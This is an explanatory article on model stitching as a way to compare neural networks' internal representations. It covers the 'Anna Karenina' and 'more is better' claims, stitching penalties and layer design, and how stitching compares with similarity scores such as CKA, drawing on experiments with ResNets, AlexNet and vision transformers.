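# Model stitching and the similarity of well-performing neural networks: the "Anna Karenina" and "more is better" findings

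## The two claims and where they come from

Model stitching compares two trained neural networks by feeding the output of one network's early layers into the other's later layers, through a small adapter, and measuring how well the hybrid does the job. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, all at Harvard University, used this method in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) to argue for two claims about networks that classify images. The "Anna Karenina" claim, named after Tolstoy's novel, is that networks that perform well end up with similar internals even when their training differed a good deal. The "more is better" claim is that a better network's early layers can replace a weaker network's early layers and make that network more accurate.

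### Layers, activations and representations

A neural network that classifies images is a series of calculations called layers. A picture enters as a grid of numbers recording the colour and brightness of each pixel. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its own coefficients (the weights), applies a simple rule such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes a new list to the next layer. The last list has one number for each possible answer, such as "cat" or "truck", and the network's answer is the one with the largest number.

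The small calculating units within a layer are its neurons. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given picture, and a layer's representation of the picture is the full list of its neurons' activations. The list means little to a person, but it is the only information about the picture that the later layers receive. For example, the sixth layer computes its activations from the fifth layer's list, without access to the picture.

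Some of these numbers correspond to recognisable things. For *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mostly in an image network called InceptionV1. They found neurons in the early layers that respond to edges and to curves at particular angles, and neurons in later layers that respond to floppy ears or wheels. They could trace how detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue combine into a dog-head detector.

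The network's weights start as random numbers. A training procedure called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then adjusts them in many small steps, each of which slightly reduces the network's errors on a batch of example pictures.

### Why equal accuracy leaves the inside open

Accuracy measures only a network's final answers, and two networks can reach the same answers in different ways. The difference can be trivial. If the neurons within a layer are reordered and keep their connections, the network computes exactly what it did before, but the layer's representation lists the same numbers in a different order.

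Networks can also differ by more than a reshuffling. A modern network has so many weights that a vast number of settings fit the training pictures equally well, and Bansal and colleagues point out that this is true even when reshuffled versions of the same setting are counted as one. Some of these settings capture general facts about what cats look like, while others amount to memorising the training set. The random starting weights and the order of the examples affect which setting SGD reaches, so two runs of the same recipe could in principle produce quite different networks.

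In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks shared a design close to AlexNet and differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracies were almost identical, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers then tried to pair each neuron in one network with a neuron in another whose activations rose and fell with it over the same images. They found no partner with a correlation above 0.5 for 17% of the neurons in the first layer and 92% in the fourth.

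Part of this difference between the networks came from matching each neuron with only one other. When Li and colleagues let several neurons in one network jointly predict a neuron in the other, the first two layers matched much better. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons was enough for a reasonable prediction. Small groups of neurons in the two networks carried the same information but divided it up differently. From the third layer on, the predictions stayed poor, and the researchers could not tell whether the representations differed or their fitting procedure had failed.

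Internal differences can also have consequences that an ordinary test misses. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports experiments on systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. Changing an arbitrary choice such as the random seed left ordinary test scores the same but changed the models' results on stress tests, which probe their behaviour under unusual conditions. Networks that behave differently on some inputs must also differ internally, so "all good networks are alike" cannot be true in every respect. The interesting version of the claim is that they are alike in some specific respect.

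### Snowflakes and Anna Karenina

Bansal and colleagues describe two deliberately simplified extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces its own kind of network, so networks that differ in starting weights, design or training objective have incompatible internals even when their scores are similar. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks arrive at roughly the same representations. For example, every good vision network would contain curve detectors, and a network with more training data or more neurons would just contain better ones.

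The "Anna Karenina" claim takes its name from the novel's opening line: "All happy families are alike; each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way." In the 1990s, Jared Diamond turned the line into a principle to explain why people domesticated so few wild animals. A species has to have a manageable diet, a fast enough growth rate, a tolerable temper and several other qualities all at once, so few species qualify. Whether neural networks can also succeed in only a few ways is in dispute, since many settings of the weights fit the same data.

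Bansal and colleagues drew two predictions from the Anna Karenina scenario. The first, which they labelled "all roads lead to Rome", is that plugging the internals of one good network into another good network should not lose much accuracy. The second, "more is better", is that plugging the internals of a more successful network into a weaker one should improve the weaker one.

Stitching tests whether part of one network can be plugged into another. The researcher takes the early layers of one network, the sender, and the later layers of another, the receiver, and freezes the weights of both. The researcher then connects them with a stitching layer, a small and usually linear map, and trains only that layer. Finally, the researcher compares the combined network's errors with those of the original receiver.

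Model stitching can be compared to passing a land surveyor's notebooks of measurements to a draughtsman at another firm, who turns them into maps. The draughtsman is used to a colleague's notebooks, so a clerk first adapts the surveyor's. The clerk may reorder columns, convert units and add figures together, but has never seen the land. If the maps are as good as usual, the surveyor's notebook (the sender's representation) must have contained what the draughtsman (the receiver) needed. The clerk's job must be simple, because a clerk with enough skill and freedom could make up for a bad notebook.

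*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) had introduced stitching layers seven years earlier, to find out whether the differences between separately trained networks are "genuine or just apparent". It called the hybrids "Franken-CNNs" (a CNN is a convolutional neural network, the usual type for images at the time). With AlexNet as the receiver and no stitching layer, the hybrids got more than 99% of ImageNet pictures wrong. With a stitching layer and a sender also trained on ImageNet, the error was 43% at the first layer, the same as AlexNet's own, and 50% at the fifth. A sender trained to recognise places did just as well at the first layer, but its error reached 65% at the fifth. So most of the incompatibility was only apparent, at least in the early layers, and more of it looked genuine in the later layers, which are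 more specific to the task.

In the more-is-better result, a hybrid with the early layers of a better network and the later layers of a weaker one makes fewer errors than the original weaker network. In one experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained the better network on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and the weaker one on 10,000. The hybrid beat the weaker network, but this comparison doesn't show how it would fare against the better one. Early layers from a wide network (one with more neurons per layer) also improved a narrow network, but the reverse swap did not improve the wide one.

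### Four statements under one name

Discussions of this work tend to run together four statements that need separate evidence:

- Good networks are alike.
- Weak networks differ from one another.
- Similarity grows with performance.
- A better network's early layers help a weaker network.

None of these implies another. Good networks could be alike and weak ones alike too, if every weak network relied on the same crude cues. Similarity could grow with performance and still be low among the best existing networks. And a sender can help a receiver that is quite different from it, since the sender's representation may contain everything the receiver uses plus much that the stitching layer discards.

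Similarity among good networks also does not guarantee that a better network's layers will fit a weaker one. For example, Bansal and colleagues suggest that a network with little training data might learn only simple features, such as sky or horizontal lines, while one with plenty of data learns complex ones, such as a blue eye or a furry ear. The weak network's later layers would then be unable to use the strong network's features, even if all strong networks learned the same ones.

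Bansal and colleagues tested two of the four: that good networks are alike, in the sense that their parts are exchangeable, and that better early layers help a weaker network. They did not compare weak networks with one another, which would have tested the second half of Tolstoy's sentence. Some of their weak networks had learned from CIFAR-10 pictures with partly or fully random labels, and one had learned only to tell animals from objects. Each served as a sender to a normally trained receiver, so the comparison was always between a weak network and a good one. If anything, the results weigh against the idea that every weak network is weak in its own way, because roughly the first half of the layers in these networks worked as well as the receiver's own, except where all the labels were random.

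Testing whether weak networks differ from one another requires training several, measuring how similar they are, and making the same measurement among good ones. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) had done something close to this three years earlier in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. Their measure searches two layers for weighted combinations of neurons whose activations correlate across the same images. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five on the same images with random labels, which the second group could only memorise. All five networks in that group had the same random labels. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels were clearly more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks were no more similar to one another than to the networks trained on true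 labels.

This is decent evidence for the "unhappy families" half of the claim, that weak networks differ from one another. But these networks were weak because they were trained on meaningless labels, and networks that are weak because they had too little data or too few neurons may behave differently. In the early layers, Morcos and colleagues found that the weak networks were as similar to one another as the good ones were. Even the good networks differed noticeably in their later layers.

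The same researchers also trained groups of networks of increasing width and found a correlation of −0.96 between test accuracy and the distance between networks. The wider networks were both more accurate and more alike, though, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of accuracy from that of width. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared 78 existing vision models and found that the strong ones cluster together while the weak ones vary more. They took this as one sign that networks are converging on a shared model of reality. The result depends on how similarity is measured, however. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak trend when they used a different and widely used similarity score.

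The two claims are easy to confuse. Huh and colleagues summarise their survey with a line modelled on Tolstoy, in which strong models are all alike and each weak one is "weak in its own way". They credit both Tolstoy and Bansal and colleagues. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) reports that a few studies found more similarity among more powerful models, and that a 2021 paper called this the Anna Karenina scenario. But the 2021 paper uses the name to mean that successful networks learn roughly the same representations. That similarity increases with performance is a different finding, which requires different experiments to establish.

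### What interpretability has at stake

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network computes internally. The work is slow, and its value depends heavily on whether findings about one network carry over to others. Olah and colleagues made three "speculative claims", one of which, universality, is that analogous features, and analogous connections between them, form across models and tasks. If universality holds in a strong form, they suggested, researchers could compile something like a "periodic table of visual features" and look for the same entries in every new model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope those models stop changing every year.

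They described their own evidence as anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in four image networks of different design, and detectors for a less obvious pattern, with fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. They also warned that correlation between neurons in two networks is weak evidence of universality, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for a dog's body will often respond to the same pictures even though they detect different things.

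Stitching avoids part of that problem because it tests whether one network can use what another supplies. But the receiving network could classify dogs well from a fur signal instead of a body signal, as long as the two occur together in the test images. Interpretability researchers would care which signal it was receiving. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that networks can be stitched together successfully while representing very different information.

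## How a stitched network is built and scored

The conclusions researchers can draw from a successful stitch depend on how flexible the stitching layer is and on its training target. A powerful enough layer could make the stitch succeed with almost any sender network, while a badly trained layer could make two compatible networks look incompatible.

### Building the hybrid

Bansal and colleagues ran most of their CIFAR-10 experiments on ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers grouped into blocks. They placed the join, where the sender's layers end and the receiver's begin, between two blocks.

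At each layer of a convolutional network, the activations form a stack of grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly one feature, such as a vertical edge, is present at each position in the picture. The stitching layer is a 1×1 convolution, which computes each output channel at a given position as a weighted sum of the input channels there, using the same weights at every position. It can reorder, rescale and mix features, but it can't move them between positions. Batch normalisation before and after the layer brings each channel to a standard scale, which makes training easier without adding to what the layer can express.

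A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. The stitching layer for these networks was a single 768×768 matrix that transformed each token separately.

Bansal and colleagues trained the stitching layer on the task's usual training images, adjusting its weights based on errors in the receiver's final output. They scored the stitched network on test images not used in training.

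### The penalty and its sign

Write $S_{\le \ell}$ for the sender's layers up to the join, $R_{>\ell}$ for the receiver's layers after it, and $\mathcal{T}$ for the family of simple maps that the researcher allows as stitching layers. The lowest loss that any map $t$ in the family can reach is

$$\mathcal{L}_\ell(S;R) = \inf_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \mathcal{L}(R_{>\ell} \circ t \circ S_{\le \ell})$$

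where $\circ$ means that the function on its left takes the output of the function on its right, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a measure of failure on the task, such as the share of test pictures that the network gets wrong. The stitching penalty compares this with the loss of the intact receiver:

$$\text{penalty} = \mathcal{L}_\ell(S;R) - \mathcal{L}(R)$$

Suppose the receiver gets 10% of the test pictures wrong. If the stitched network gets 12% wrong, the penalty is 2 percentage points, and the sender's early layers work slightly worse for the receiver than its own did. If the stitched network gets 9% wrong, the penalty is −1 point, and the sender's layers work better. The formula doesn't include the sender's own error, so the penalty can be negative even when the sender does better by itself than the stitched network does, for example by getting only 6% wrong.

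Bansal and colleagues make a sign error in their definition. They write that the sender's representation is at least as good as the receiver's early layers if the penalty is "non-negative", but by their own formula the penalty must be zero or negative. The error remains in the version published at the NeurIPS conference. Consistent with the formula, their appendix describes a successful case as a "negative stitching penalty".

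The formula refers to the best map in the family, but researchers have only the map that their training run found. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) note in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, a concurrent study of stitching, that the measured performance of a stitched network is a lower bound on what the best map would achieve. Apart from sampling noise in the test set, the true penalty may be smaller than the measured one but not larger.

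### How much freedom the stitching layer has

The last blocks of ResNet-18 have 512 channels, so a 1×1 convolution used as a stitching layer there has 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights. That is about 2.3% of the about 11.2 million weights in the CIFAR-10 version of the network. After the first layer, which has 64 channels, the stitching layer has only 4,096 weights.

Restricting the map to a 1×1 convolution matters because it limits the number of weights. The first layer outputs 64 channels on a 32×32 grid, or 65,536 numbers. An unrestricted linear map between two such outputs would have 4.3 billion weights, several hundred times as many as the network itself.

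Bansal and colleagues tested whether a somewhat more flexible stitching layer would change the result. They let the layer combine activations from a square of neighbouring positions, up to 9×9, which multiplies the number of weights by as much as 81. The test error hardly changed when both networks were good. To check that the layer was not replacing the sender's computation, they also stitched in an untrained sender with random weights, which gave a high penalty at the later joins.

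The choice of family also determines which differences between networks count as superficial. If the researcher allows only reorderings, a penalty of zero means the two networks have interchangeable neurons in a different order. With a 1×1 convolution, it means each channel the receiver needs can be computed as a weighted sum of the sender's channels. Csiszárik and colleagues found that these sums can have few terms. They could still find a useful alignment with 80–90% of the stitching weights driven to exactly zero. This fits Li and colleagues' earlier finding that small groups of neurons in one network can predict a neuron in another.

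Almudévar and Ortega (2026) argue in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that similarity only has a meaning relative to a family of allowed maps, because two representations that differ under a rigid family may be equivalent under a more flexible one. A report that two networks "can be stitched" is incomplete unless it names the type of layer that joined them.

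### What the layer trains towards

Researchers train the layer to reduce the task loss directly, as the formula for the penalty suggests, or use other targets. Here, $h_t(x) = R_{>\ell}(t(S_{\le \ell}(x)))$ is the stitched network's output on picture $x$, $y$ is the correct label, and CE is cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the network gives less probability to the target answer. Each method below searches for the map $t$ that minimizes an average over the training pictures.

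- Task-loss fitting aims at the correct labels: $\min_t \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CE}(h_t(x), y)]$.
- Soft-label matching aims at the probabilities that the intact receiver gives to each possible answer, including its mistakes: $\min_t \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CE}(h_t(x), R(x))]$.
- Direct matching aims at the receiver's own activations at the join: $\min_t \mathbb{E}\,\|t(S_{\le \ell}(x)) - R_{\le \ell}(x)\|^2$.
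- Final-feature matching aims at the receiver's activations in its last layer $N$ before the classifier: $\min_t \mathbb{E}\,\|R_{\ell \to N}(t(S_{\le \ell}(x))) - R_{\le N}(x)\|^2$, where $R_{\ell \to N}$ stands for the receiver's layers between the join and layer $N$.

Bansal and colleagues used task-loss fitting. Csiszárik and colleagues mostly used soft labels, but also tried the correct labels, with very similar results. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, found that the two can give different results in some settings and so treat them separately.

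Direct matching with a linear map is an ordinary least-squares problem, so it needs no gradual training. The sender's activations form a matrix $X$ and the receiver's form a matrix $Y$, with one row for each position in each picture and one column for each channel. The best matrix is $M = X^{+}Y$, where $X^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $X$, a generalisation of the inverse that exists for any matrix. The calculation uses neither the labels nor the receiver's later layers.

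Direct matching therefore takes little compute, but it doesn't account for what the receiver does next. Csiszárik and colleagues compared it with soft-label training on three convolutional designs, joining pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On a ResNet-20, soft-label training kept nearly all of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching did fairly well at many joins, but accuracy collapsed at several others.

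This is because least squares prioritizes the directions in which activations vary most, which may not be the ones the receiver's decision depends on. The same researchers showed this by forcing the stitching layer through a bottleneck of 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. A bottleneck chosen for the task did better than one that preserved as much of the variation as possible.

Part of the shortfall may come from how researchers usually carry out direct matching. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that it did worse when the map was fitted on as few as 100 images and the networks' batch-normalisation averages were left unchanged. Those averages need updating because the stitched network's activations have different averages from the ones the receiver had in its own training. When they used the full training set and updated the averages, direct matching became more competitive.

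Task-loss fitting has the opposite weakness. It can produce any activations that make the receiver output the right answer, including ones the receiver would never produce itself. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) rejects it as a measure of similarity for this reason.

### When the training fails

Gradual training can also get stuck. Csiszárik and colleagues trained the stitching layer for one pair of networks 100 times, starting half of the runs from random weights and half from the least-squares solution. Most runs ended with similar accuracy. The least-squares starts did consistently well, but some of the random starts ended in poor solutions.

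The gap can be much larger. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched large general-purpose image networks trained on different data with different methods. They included DINOv2, trained on about 142 million unlabeled pictures, and SigLIP2, trained on pictures with text. Both are 24-layer transformers. The stitching layer was a two-layer perceptron (two linear maps with a simple non-linear function between them), and the task was to sort satellite pictures into 62 categories such as airfield and hospital.

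Mai and colleagues used the labels to train the stitching layer from three starting points, with DINOv2 as the sender and SigLIP2 as the receiver. The table gives the stitched network's accuracy in per cent for joins at six depths.

| Starting point | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 25.1 | 39.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
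| Direct matching | 33.1 | 57.8 | 59.3 | 67.3 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Final-feature matching | 51.7 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |

For comparison, a linear classifier on top of the intact networks reached 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP2. At layer 2, a stitching layer trained on the task loss from random weights reached 25.1%, while the same sender, receiver and type of stitching layer reached 51.7% when training started from better weights. The low figure reflected a failure of training, but on its own it would have suggested that the networks' early layers were incompatible.

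Almost all of the recovery came from the matching rather than the labels. Final-feature matching alone, with a linear classifier on top, gave 51.4%. Direct matching alone gave 49.4%, and subsequent training on labels lowered this to 33.1%.

Mai and colleagues think early joins are difficult because so many frozen layers follow them. The training signal comes from a single label per image and must pass back through all of those layers to reach the only trainable part. Direct matching avoids this problem, and it brought the activations at the join very close to the receiver's own. But the small remaining differences grew through the frozen layers, and the final activations ended up much further apart.

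This result does not carry over directly to the linear stitching layers of 2021. When Mai and colleagues used a linear layer at the same join, with the same two stages of training, accuracy was only 26.1%. The experiment doesn't show whether the two representations match only through a non-linear map or the linear layer also failed to train well. With SigLIP2 as the sender and DINOv2 as the receiver, a linear layer at the same depth did almost as well as the perceptron, at 50.3% against 53.8%. Neither network had trained on satellite pictures, so the stitching layer could learn part of the task itself. Mai and colleagues measured this effect with a self-stitch control, which puts the same trainable layer inside a single network.

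Better training does not fix every join, however. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) tested a grid of joins into CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. For each join, the researchers computed the direct-matching error in closed form and then trained the stitched network end to end, which could change more than the stitching layer. Joins beyond CLIP's early blocks had a matching error about ten times higher, and even after training they ranked the correct match first for below 5% of queries, compared with around 49% for the earlier joins. Among the joins with a low matching error, the error was a poor predictor of which would work best. The join with the lowest error scored 48.3%, against 49.7% for the best one.

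A low penalty is easier to interpret than a high one because it shows that training found a suitable map. A high penalty shows only that one training procedure didn't find one. It becomes convincing evidence that no such map exists once training has also failed with several other starting points and targets.

### Simpler ways to compare two networks

Lenc and Vedaldi found that hybrids joined directly, without a stitching layer, fail. Csiszárik and colleagues later saw the same on CIFAR-10, where the average cross-entropy between the stitched network's outputs and the receiver's was about 7.0 for a small ten-layer network and 4.7 for a ResNet-20. Both are worse than the 2.3 that would come from giving each of the ten classes the same probability.

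At the other extreme, a researcher can use full fine-tuning, which keeps the sender's early layers and retrains everything after them. The later layers then have so much freedom that they may perform well whatever they receive from the sender. Bansal and colleagues tried this with ResNet-164, a much deeper network, and found that the test could fail to distinguish trained early layers from random ones.

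A third option is a linear probe, a single linear classifier that predicts the label from a layer's activations. It works well for late layers, where the classes are already nearly separate. Early layers represent edges and textures, which need much more processing before they indicate a cat or a truck, so a probe on an early layer of an excellent network scores worse than a probe on a late layer of a mediocre one. Stitching avoids this problem because the receiver's later layers do the remaining processing. A probe also can't show whether two networks are compatible, since it involves only one of them.

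### Scores that need no hybrid

The main alternative to stitching is to compare how two networks arrange the same set of pictures. Researchers pass $n$ pictures through both networks and record the activations in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per picture and one column per neuron. They then subtract each column's average from the entries in that column.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. In its usual linear form it is

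$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F \; \|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The formula is easier to understand through the table $XX^{\top}$, which has one entry for every pair of pictures and records how similar the first network's activations are for that pair. $YY^{\top}$ is the same table for the second network. CKA treats each table as one long list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common.

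Rotating a representation or multiplying all of it by one number doesn't change CKA, because neither changes the relative similarities between pictures. Stretching some directions more than others does change it, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that a score unaffected by every invertible linear map can't tell representations apart once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are pictures, as wide convolutional layers often do. They also argued that the size of a direction carries information, since separately trained networks tend to agree on which directions are large.

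Huh and colleagues used a more local score for their survey of vision models. For each picture $i$, they found its $k$ nearest neighbours according to each network, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and counted how many the two sets share. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share:

$$m(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

The comparison used 1,000 pictures and $k = 10$. If two networks have four of a picture's ten neighbours in common, that picture contributes 0.4. Two unrelated representations would score about 0.01, so a low score can still be well above chance.

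The two scores are closely related. Huh and colleagues point out that if CKA's sum includes only pairs that are near neighbours in both networks, and counts those pairs equally, the result is the nearest-neighbour score up to a constant factor. CKA also includes distant pairs, so two networks score lower if they differ in how dissimilar they make an orange and Bill Gates. Huh and colleagues consider such differences unimportant. They had found only a very weak trend using CKA.

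### Functional and structural similarity

CKA and the nearest-neighbour score measure structural similarity, or how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs geometrically, while stitching measures functional similarity, or whether two representations can serve the same later computation. The differences between the two kinds of measure matter for both of the 2021 claims.

Both structural scores are symmetric, so swapping the networks changes nothing. They can show that two representations are far apart but not that one is better, so they can't test the more-is-better claim. Stitching has a direction, and Almudévar and Ortega give a simple case in which only one direction works. A layer's input can always replace its output, because the layer itself maps one to the other, but the output can't replace the input if the layer has discarded information. They conclude that two representations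 are functionally similar only if stitching succeeds in both directions.

They also connect the penalty to information theory. If the loss is cross-entropy, the penalty equals the amount of information about the label that the receiver's representation offers beyond the sender's, counting only information that the allowed maps and the receiver's later layers can use. Their formula replaces any negative penalty with zero, so it can detect that a sender lacks information but not that it improves on the receiver's early layers. Their practical score divides the stitched network's accuracy by the receiver's and takes the lower result of the two directions. In the earlier example, the ratio would be 88/90, or 0.98, for the hybrid with 12% error and 91/90, or 1.01, for the one with 9% error.

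Stitching also measures similarity in more meaningful units than CKA. A penalty of 3 points means that the receiver gets 3 more pictures in every hundred wrong with the sender's early layers than with its own. A drop in CKA from 0.9 to 0.8 doesn't translate into a number of errors in this way.

Stitching and CKA differ most clearly in how they treat useless features. Bansal and colleagues imagine adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation. A stitching layer can give the noise a weight of zero, so the stitching penalty stays the same, but CKA between the old and new versions falls. The size of the drop depends on how variance is spread across the original representation. If the original had 512 uncorrelated coordinates, each with the same variance as a noise coordinate, CKA would be $\sqrt{512/1512}$, or about 0.58. If the same total variance lay along a single direction,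 CKA would stay above 0.99, because directions with high variance dominate the score.

Stitching ignores features that are useless for the task, so the result depends on which task is chosen. A stitch that works for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 does not show whether both networks distinguish breeds of dog. Almudévar and Ortega prove that similarity on a detailed task guarantees similarity on any coarser version of it, such as telling animals from objects, but not the reverse. The most detailed task is to reconstruct the whole picture, and two representations that are equivalent for that task are equivalent for every other, provided that the stitching layer can be as complex as necessary.

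A perfect score on a structural measure such as CKA doesn't guarantee good stitching when the stitching layer is simple. Shuffling the positions in a layer's grids, in the same way for every picture, leaves CKA at exactly 1, because the shuffle is a kind of rotation and CKA is unaffected by rotation. But a 1×1 convolution can't undo the shuffle, and the receiver's later layers depend on which features are next to each other, so Bansal and colleagues expect the stitched network to perform worse.

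Csiszárik and colleagues produced the opposite mismatch, in which CKA was low but accuracy was preserved. They cut a trained network in two and inserted a linear layer that at first changed nothing. They trained this layer to lower the CKA between the activations on either side of it while preserving the network's accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy stayed essentially the same. By comparison, CKA averaged 0.92 when separately trained networks of the same general design were stitched.

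## Joining equally good networks

If good networks have similar internals, a hybrid of two good networks should make about as many errors as the intact receiver, wherever the researcher joins them.

### Object networks and scene networks

Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of three similarly designed networks to the later layers of AlexNet, which had an error of 43% on ImageNet before stitching. One of the three was trained on ImageNet, like AlexNet. Another was trained on Places, a collection of photographs labelled by type of scene, and the last on a mixture of the two datasets. The researchers trained a stitching layer on ImageNet's labels after each of the five convolutional layers. The table gives the joined networks' errors in per cent.

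| Join after layer | ImageNet sender | Mixed sender | Places sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| 3 | 46 | 47 | 50 |
| 4 | 46 | 49 | 54 |
| 5 | 50 | 52 | 65 |

The penalty grew with depth, and fastest for the sender whose training differed most from AlexNet's. After the fifth layer, it was 7 points with the ImageNet sender and 22 points with the Places sender.

The hybrid with five Places layers still classified 35% of the pictures correctly, in a test with 1,000 possible answers. A network trained to recognise scenes therefore computed much of what AlexNet needed to recognise objects. But even two networks trained on the same pictures for the same task were not fully interchangeable at the fifth layer.

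### The same training with a different random start

Bansal and colleagues tested pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They trained one pair for each of six designs: ResNet-18, versions of it with half and twice as many channels, the much deeper ResNet-164, a plain five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. The transformers learned from five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, and the other networks learned from CIFAR-10 itself. The researchers then used CIFAR-10 to stitch each pair together at a series of points from the first layers to the last. The hybrids' error rates were at most about 3 percentage points above the receiver's.

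They found similar results when the two networks had trained on sets of pictures with none in common, so memorising the same examples cannot be the only reason the networks fit together.

A penalty of 3 percentage points is large for networks that make so few errors, though it is small compared with the 90% error of random guessing. The ResNet-20s that Csiszárik and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had an error of about 8%, so 3 more points would mean over a third more mistakes.

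Bansal and colleagues called the property they had found *stitching connectivity*. For a sender and a receiver with $L$ layers each, let $S_i$ be the hybrid made of the sender's first $i$ layers, a trained stitching layer and the receiver's remaining layers. $S_0$ is the intact receiver and $S_L$ is the intact sender. The two networks are stitching-connected if every one of $S_0, S_1, \ldots, S_L$ has a test loss comparable to the receiver's.

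The conjecture is that SGD almost always produces stitching-connected networks. For "natural" designs and data, two networks with the same design and training method would be stitching-connected, even with independent random seeds and independent samples from the same data source. If so, SGD consistently finds weight settings with interchangeable parts among the many that fit the training images. The conjecture is informal because it doesn't define "natural" or set a threshold for a comparable loss. The direct evidence for "almost always" was also thin, with only one pair of networks per design.

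Stitching connectivity resembles an older finding called mode connectivity, where a mode is a network's set of weights after training. Researchers had found that a curved path with almost no rise in error often connects one network's weights to another's. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter version in which the path is a straight line, so every weighted average $\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, must have about the same error as the original networks. Independently trained networks usually fail this test until someone reorders the neurons in one to match the other. Even with reordering, Zhou and colleagues followed earlier work in making their ResNets 32 times wider to remove the rise in error. According to *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025), the straight-line version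 does not always hold outside computer vision. Stitching allows more than reordering at the join, because the stitching layer can also mix neurons, but it leaves all the other weights unchanged. It also gives a series of separate networks instead of a continuous path, and each step is easy to interpret because it takes one more layer from the sender.

### How simple a map is enough

Csiszárik and colleagues tested many more hybrids, training about 20,000 stitching layers in all. Their standard stitching layer was affine (a 1×1 convolution plus a constant). They joined networks with the same design but different random starting weights, using a ten-layer convolutional network and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and Inception V1 on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For each face, the network predicted 40 yes-or-no attributes.

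Most hybrids kept nearly all of the receiver's accuracy, and the researchers matched every pair they tried. They looked for exceptions by training networks with and without batch normalisation and with different versions of gradient descent. The worst results came from joining ResNet-20s after the first convolutional layer, where the hybrids kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy. The intact network classified about 92% of the pictures correctly, so the penalty was around 18 percentage points, compared with the 3 points that Bansal and colleagues found. Hybrids of wider ResNet-20s kept more of the receiver's accuracy.

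Besides sparse and bottleneck maps, the researchers tried orthogonal maps, which can rotate or reflect a representation but not stretch it, and fitted them by direct matching. In the later layers, these did as well as unrestricted linear maps fitted the same way. Little stretching is therefore needed to fit one network's activations to the other's at that depth, so the activations have a similar shape as well as similar content.

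On CelebA, hybrids of two networks with different random starts kept between 99.84% and 100.08% of the receiver's accuracy at nine different joins. When the sender had trained on ImageNet instead, the figure fell from 99.77% at the earliest join to 97.02% at the last. These percentages understate the loss, because most of the attributes appear in far more or far fewer than half of the pictures. A program that ignored the picture and always gave the more common answer would reach 87.63% of the receiver's accuracy. The hybrid with the most ImageNet layers lost about a quarter of the receiver's advantage over that program. As with AlexNet and Places, a sender trained on another task worked well at early joins and less well at later ones.

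### Networks trained without labels

Two networks that differ only in their random initialization have much in common, so stitching them together is a fairly easy test of the Anna Karenina claim. Bansal and colleagues made the test harder by changing how they trained the sender.

Self-supervised methods train a network on pictures without labels such as "cat". SimCLR trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture and different outputs for different pictures. SwAV and DINO also use altered copies, but SwAV sorts them into clusters, and DINO trains a network to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself.

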